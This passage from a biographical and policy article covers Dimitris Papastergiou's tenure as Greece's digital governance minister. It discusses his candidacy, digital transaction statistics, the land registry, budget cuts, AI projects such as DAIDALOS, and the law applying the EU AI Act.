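He left Trikala about six months before the end of his second term. Nikos Sakkas has since become mayor there, and a KEDE press release of June 2026 names Lazaros Kyrizoglou as the union's president. Whoever replaced him in either post in the summer of 2023 soon faced a vote, because the municipal elections took place that October and KEDE's assembly had to elect a new board by the end of February 2024.

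### A minister without a seat in parliament

Papastergiou was not elected to parliament in 2023 and has held no seat since. The Greek constitution allows ministers to serve without one. The president of the republic appoints them on the prime minister's proposal, and they only have to meet the conditions for standing for parliament: Greek citizenship, the right to vote and a minimum age of 25.

In parliament he can do most of what other ministers do. He may attend any sitting, and the speaker must let him speak when he asks. He can present bills for the government and answer MPs' questions, and parliament can require him to appear before it or its committees.

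He cannot vote in parliament, whether on his own bills or on a motion of confidence in the government. This made little practical difference after June 2023, when New Democracy had seven seats more than the 151 needed for a majority.

The stronger objection to such appointments is about accountability, because no constituency can vote Papastergiou out as minister the way Trikala could have when he was mayor. The prime minister can dismiss him, and parliament can remove him by passing a censure motion against him personally. In practice, he therefore depends on Mitsotakis more than a minister with his own voters does.

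### The candidacy for 2027

On 11 June 2026 New Democracy announced that Papastergiou would stand in Trikala in the parliamentary election due in 2027. Mitsotakis made the decision as party leader, according to Enikos. In the same announcement, the party named the deputy education minister, Nikos Papaioannou, for a Thessaloniki constituency and its spokeswoman, Alexandra Sdoukou, for one in Athens.

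The party selected Papastergiou as a candidate a year before the vote as part of a wider plan, not as a sign of special favour. To Manifesto, a Greek news site, reported that the leadership wanted to settle the candidacies of non-parliamentary ministers and deputy ministers early, along with those of some other officials and MPs.

Papastergiou told a local radio station that he had discussed the possibility with Mitsotakis and would not have refused if asked. Greek voters choose a party list and can then mark a cross beside the candidates they prefer, so he will compete with other New Democracy candidates for the party's seats in Trikala. TrikalaNews reported that he called these personal votes "secondary" and said the priority was a majority for New Democracy. A loyal candidate would be expected to say this, and he risks little by saying it, because a well-known former mayor starts with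 an advantage in personal votes.

The same article was less respectful about his record, saying with obvious irony that he could move on to the rest of Greece now that Trikala had no potholes or traffic problems left. He had already answered such criticism by saying that the people of Trikala knew who he was and what he had done.

This appears to be his first candidacy for parliament. The constitution requires mayors to resign before they stand, and he was mayor from 2014 until he joined the cabinet, so he cannot have run in a national election in those years. His biographies mention no earlier attempt, although they leave gaps before 2014. Losing in 2027 would not bar him from another cabinet post, since a prime minister could again appoint him from outside parliament.

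## Laws, digital services and AI policy as minister

The Ministry of Digital Governance runs systems that the rest of the Greek state depends on. It is responsible for gov.gr, the government's cloud computing and the Interoperability Centre, through which public registers exchange data. It also oversees the land registry and the national cybersecurity authority. It has less control over what people use these systems for, since other ministries decide what a tax return or benefit claim must contain.

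In 2022, the year before Papastergiou took over, public systems handled 1.2 billion digital transactions. Greece already had a law covering AI, Law 4961/2022, and a programme of digital projects that relied on the EU's Recovery Fund. He therefore shares the credit for much of what follows with his predecessor, Pierrakakis.

### The longer title

Papastergiou's title has become longer since his appointment. In a press release on 27 February 2026, the ministry's General Secretariat of Information Systems called him Minister of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence, but used the ministry's old name in the next sentence.

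Both names stayed in use after that. The ministry's AI directorate used the short name on its letterhead in June, and so did the parliamentary committee that examined the AI bill in July. The news site iefimerida.gr used the long name when the bill passed.

It is unclear which act, if any, changed the name. Greek governments normally rename a ministry by presidential decree, and papers sent to parliament should then use the new name. The longer name may therefore have started as a label for press releases, or officials may have been slow to update their templates.

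### What the transaction figures count

The ministry's best-known result is the number of digital transactions. The General Secretariat counted more than 2.7 billion in 2025, up 17% from 2024 and 86% from 2023. But this total combines user logins with tax or online-banking credentials and data exchanges between public registers, which require citizens only to give consent.

| Transactions (millions, rounded) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
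|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users logging in | 785 | 1,144 | 1,899 | 1,938 |
| Exchanges between state systems | 442 | 310 | 411 | 772 |
| Total | 1,227 | 1,454 | 2,309 | 2,711 |

Logins rose by 66% in 2024 but by only 2% in 2025. Exchanges between state systems produced about 90% of the growth in 2025. Starting from 2023 also raises the headline figure, because exchanges had fallen by 30% that year.

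Even the number of logins is a poor measure of how many people use the services. Logins come to more than 180 a year per inhabitant of Greece, so presumably many are by accountants and companies.

More exchanges between public offices can still benefit citizens. If a benefits office gets a family's details directly from the civil register, the family doesn't have to fetch a certificate. The new version of gov.gr promised for 2027 applies this idea and should spare people from carrying documents from one public office to another. The number of certificates that public offices still ask for would be a better test of that version than the number of transactions.

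### Local services, the land registry and Kids Wallet

The AI bill of July 2026 included two changes to everyday services that had little to do with AI. Municipalities will be able to use the central system for putting administrative procedures online, and public bodies that offer digital services must join support.gov.gr, a common helpdesk. The State Accounting Office, which costs bills for parliament, estimated that the two changes would together cost about €5.45 million. They are an obvious priority for a former mayor, and small municipalities could hardly build such systems themselves.

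The same bill sets up an online register, for €59,200 a year before tax, where municipalities can record disabled parking spaces and access points. Maria-Alexandra Kefala, who presented the bill for New Democracy, told parliament that the register would map and check these places in real time. That will only work if municipalities keep the entries up to date.

Papastergiou told the parliamentary committee on 10 July that the land registry had reached 99% of the land survey but still had about 200,000 pending cases, Sofokleousin.gr reported. He said he was not presenting a "magic picture". According to Kefala, the backlog had been 290,000 a year earlier, so it fell by almost a third. She also explained that the 99% refers to properties whose registry data officials have posted, which does not mean that every ownership dispute has been settled.

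The personal number, a single identifier for dealing with the state, has caused more political trouble. Protothema's *The digital transformation of 2025 in Greece* (2025) put the number of people who had one at 9.3 million. In July 2026 Dimitris Natsios, leader of the small religious conservative party Niki, told parliament that six in ten Greeks had not taken theirs, and he advised them not to hurry. The two figures conflict unless they refer to different things. The ministry may have counted numbers it had created, while Natsios may have counted people who had collected theirs, but he gave no source.

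Kids Wallet is the ministry's main tool for protecting children online. It lets parents control which apps and services a child uses on a phone and can verify the child's age. Papastergiou said Greece was among the first countries to build the European approach to age verification into such an app. How well the app protects children depends on how many families install it and whether the big platforms accept its age checks, but Protothema gave no figures on either.

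### The €3.3 billion programme and the planned cut

In late December 2025, two and a half years into Papastergiou's term, the ministry was carrying out 109 digital projects, divided into 309 smaller ones, with a total budget of €3.3 billion. According to Protothema, it had paid out €1.6 billion, about half of the budget, including €555 million in 2025, and expected to pay another €200 million by the end of the year.

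Contractors scanning public archives had digitised 817.5 million pages of court, health, land registry and migration records, or 68% of the total, and were due to finish in summer 2026. Another project, worth €452 million, is meant to bring ultra-fast broadband to about 480,000 households and businesses, at roughly €940 each.

On 2 February 2026, sixteen opposition MPs, including Theofilos Xanthopoulos of the left-wing party SYRIZA, asked about planned cuts to the digital ministry's budget. Their question, Βουλή των Ελλήνων's *Από που θα κόψετε 670 εκατ. (ή 60%) των δαπανών* (2026), cites the finance ministry's plan for 2026 to 2029, under which the digital ministry's yearly spending would be €670 million, or 60%, lower in 2029 than in 2025. The MPs warned that cuts on this scale would run the ministry down.

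The MPs also listed cuts to four budget lines that add up to about €978 million, well above the €670 million they gave as the total cut. Their percentages imply that these lines made up the ministry's whole 2025 budget of about €1.12 billion, so about €308 million must appear in 2029 under some other heading. The finance ministry has probably not yet assigned this money to a purpose. The overall cut is therefore a better guide than the 89% and 90% cuts to particular lines, which are less alarming than they look.

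Expiring EU money is the most likely explanation for the cut. Countries had to complete their Recovery Fund projects by the end of August 2026, and the EU stops paying at the end of that year. The digital ministry's project payments for 2025, between €555 million and €755 million, are also close to the planned reduction. This is an inference from the dates and amounts, and it is unclear whether Papastergiou gave this answer or any other.

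Even if the explanation is right, the MPs would still have a point, because new systems need maintenance, security updates and staff for years after the EU has paid to build them. Trikala faced a smaller version of this problem when outside money paid for its pilots but not for a permanent service.

### The AI secretariat, DAIDALOS and the low rankings

In July 2025 the government set up a Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance, which reports directly to Papastergiou. It plans and coordinates AI policy for the whole state. Its work overlaps with services the ministry already offers, such as mAigov, an assistant on gov.gr that answers questions about public services in ordinary language. The land registry uses AI to help prepare the legal check of property contracts.

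DAIDALOS, a national supercomputer at Lavrio, south-east of Athens, is the largest piece of equipment in the plan. It is meant to give researchers, start-ups and smaller companies computing power they could not afford to buy. In December 2025 Protothema reported that it was due in spring 2026. By 5 June 2026 it was still not running, and the ministry expected it to start "within 2026". It is unclear whether it has started since.

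Pharos, a related project, is an "AI factory", the EU's term for a centre that offers computing, data and expert help. It focuses on health, the Greek language and culture, and sustainable development. In December 2025, Parliament approved the law creating it. The government has also announced a €30 million AI supercomputer in Kozani, in northern Greece, and the ministry wants a second AI factory in the north for farming and energy.

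The ministry mostly described these plans in its answer to Frangiskos Parasyris, an opposition MP who had asked on 27 May 2026 why surveys put Greece near the bottom for AI and productivity. The written reply of 5 June came from Sotiria Mamai, the head of the ministry's AI directorate, rather than from Papastergiou.

Mamai argued that people often confuse AI use by individuals, businesses and the public sector. She cited Eurostat data for 2025 showing that Greeks were among the most familiar in the EU with generative AI. She added that use by businesses and the public sector depends heavily on the structure of the economy and on public infrastructure.

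The distinction is fair, and it probably explains why Greece can do well in one ranking and badly in another. But Parasyris had asked about productivity, and a country where many people use chatbots may still have few companies that earn more because of AI. Mamai gave no figures for business use and did not dispute that it was low. She instead listed the ministry's projects, several of them unfinished, in effect asking for more time.

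### The law applying the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. It sets stricter duties for high-risk systems and requires companies to label certain AI-generated content. As an EU regulation, it applies in Greece without being passed into national law, but parliament still had to decide who would enforce it and how to punish violations.

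EU member states were supposed to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. Papastergiou's ministry opened the public consultation on its implementation bill on 21 June 2026, according to Panhellenic Post's *Greece launches public consultation on AI Act implementation bill* (2026). The consultation closed at 9 a.m. on 6 July. The State Accounting Office signed its report on the bill that evening, and the committee started work three days later. This left the ministry very little time to use the comments.

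Parliament passed the bill by majority on 16 July 2026, and it is now Law 5321/2026. Mamai had written in June that Greece would be one of the first EU countries to bring the rules into national law. That may be true, but Greece was still almost a year late.

The main supervisor is the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (DPA), which is independent of the government. The DPA explained after the vote that it deals with banned practices, many high-risk systems and the transparency rules. It also receives complaints and acts as Greece's contact point for the European Commission. The DPA must assess certain high-risk systems before the police, migration or asylum authorities start using them.

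The telecommunications regulator, EETT, approves and monitors the organisations that test other AI systems against the rules. It also hosts a centre for AI expertise and a "regulatory sandbox", run jointly with the DPA, where companies can try out systems under supervision. The ministry keeps a register of the AI systems that public bodies use. Anyone who removes the machine-readable labels from AI-generated content faces both imprisonment and a fine.

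Kefala defended the choice of the DPA, saying that it is independent and already knows the field, so the state does not have to build a new authority. This is a good argument, since a ministry that promotes AI in public services should not also police it. The weakness is staffing. On 10 July, representatives of several bodies told the parliamentary committee that they needed specialists, incentives and better working conditions.

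Papastergiou agreed with them. He said the state could not just hand them new responsibilities, and he promised to work with them "immediately" on protecting their work and on incentives. The bill contains transitional rules on staff for the DPA. But the State Accounting Office gave no estimate of the DPA's extra running costs, although it estimated that the bill's 80 new legal posts at the land registry would cost about €5.9 million.

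The sharpest objection was to the bill's repeal of parts of Law 4961/2022, the earlier Greek law. Semina Digeni of the Communist Party told parliament that the repealed parts include employers' duty to inform workers when they use AI in the workplace, and the duty to assess the effects of public-sector systems that do not count as high-risk.

The Accounting Office confirmed that the bill repeals provisions of the 2022 law but did not list them, so the details here rely on Digeni's speech. If she is right, workers would lose some protection for AI systems that are not classed as high-risk. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and managing staff. The government presumably wants the repeals so that companies do not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

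Plefsi Eleftherias, a small opposition party that challenged the bill's constitutionality, objected that the public register would list AI systems but not the data used to train and run them. Its speaker also complained that the law divides responsibility among too many bodies without making clear who settles conflicts between them. The objection about the register is stronger, because citizens who find a system there still won't learn whether it uses their data.

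According to the record of the debate, both parties voted against the bill. PASOK, the main centre-left party, supported applying the AI Act but criticised how the government was doing it. It had reserved its position in committee, as had SYRIZA, Greek Solution and Niki. A later EU regulation has amended parts of the AI Act, including some on how it applies and who supervises it (Hellenic DPA's *Legal Framework*).

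### His views on AI

In interviews and speeches in 2026, Papastergiou stressed trust, clear rules, transparency, human oversight and national digital sovereignty. Most of these are also principles of the AI Act, which he was then taking through parliament, so it is hard to tell how far they reflect his personal convictions rather than the case any minister would make for such a law.

Of Papastergiou's themes, digital sovereignty goes furthest beyond the Act. Reporter.gr quoted him as wanting Greece to be "digitally sovereign and innovative" in 2030. In the July debate, though not in reply to that remark, Digeni said that Greece could not be sovereign while it relied on American cloud services and foreign models, and she pointed to the government's agreements with OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

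DAIDALOS and Pharos would let Greek researchers and companies do some of their work on public machines in Greece. But they would not give the country a leading AI model of its own, and the state would probably keep buying foreign services for many tasks. Becoming less dependent on those services would be a more realistic aim than sovereignty.

Papastergiou has also responded to people who worry about an impersonal state and are tired of the growing number of online platforms. In an interview that tameteora.gr republished on 20 July 2026, he pointed to AI and to a new common system for managing the state's dealings with citizens. This system adds another platform, but a common helpdesk could reduce the number of places where people have to ask for help, provided that public bodies close their old channels.

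His position on risks from advanced AI itself, such as systems that people can no longer reliably control, is unclear. He supports human oversight, but a minister can want an official to check an AI system's decisions without having a view on what much more capable systems might do.

In the July debate, the speaker for Plefsi Eleftherias asked who would be responsible if a system that had passed its assessment later gained new abilities or began to behave differently. She said the bill did not make this clear.

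A more immediate criticism is that AI will help a badly run state make its mistakes faster. Apostolos Panas, who spoke for PASOK, said similarly that AI does not forgive sloppy work, weak structures or poor coordination. The land registry is an example. Alexandros Markogiannakis, an MP from Papastergiou's own side, told parliament that registration in Crete had ignored the island's history of land ownership and harmed the property rights of thousands of residents. If officials use AI to apply the wrong rules faster, they will make more wrong decisions.

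Papastergiou's closest replies were his admission to the committee that the land registry still had a lot of work to do and his promises on skills and staff. He accepts that the institutions need strengthening, but he is introducing AI at the same time. This is defensible for an assistant that explains procedures, where a wrong answer mostly wastes someone's time. It is riskier for property contracts, where the legal check needs an official with the time and knowledge to disagree with the software's output.
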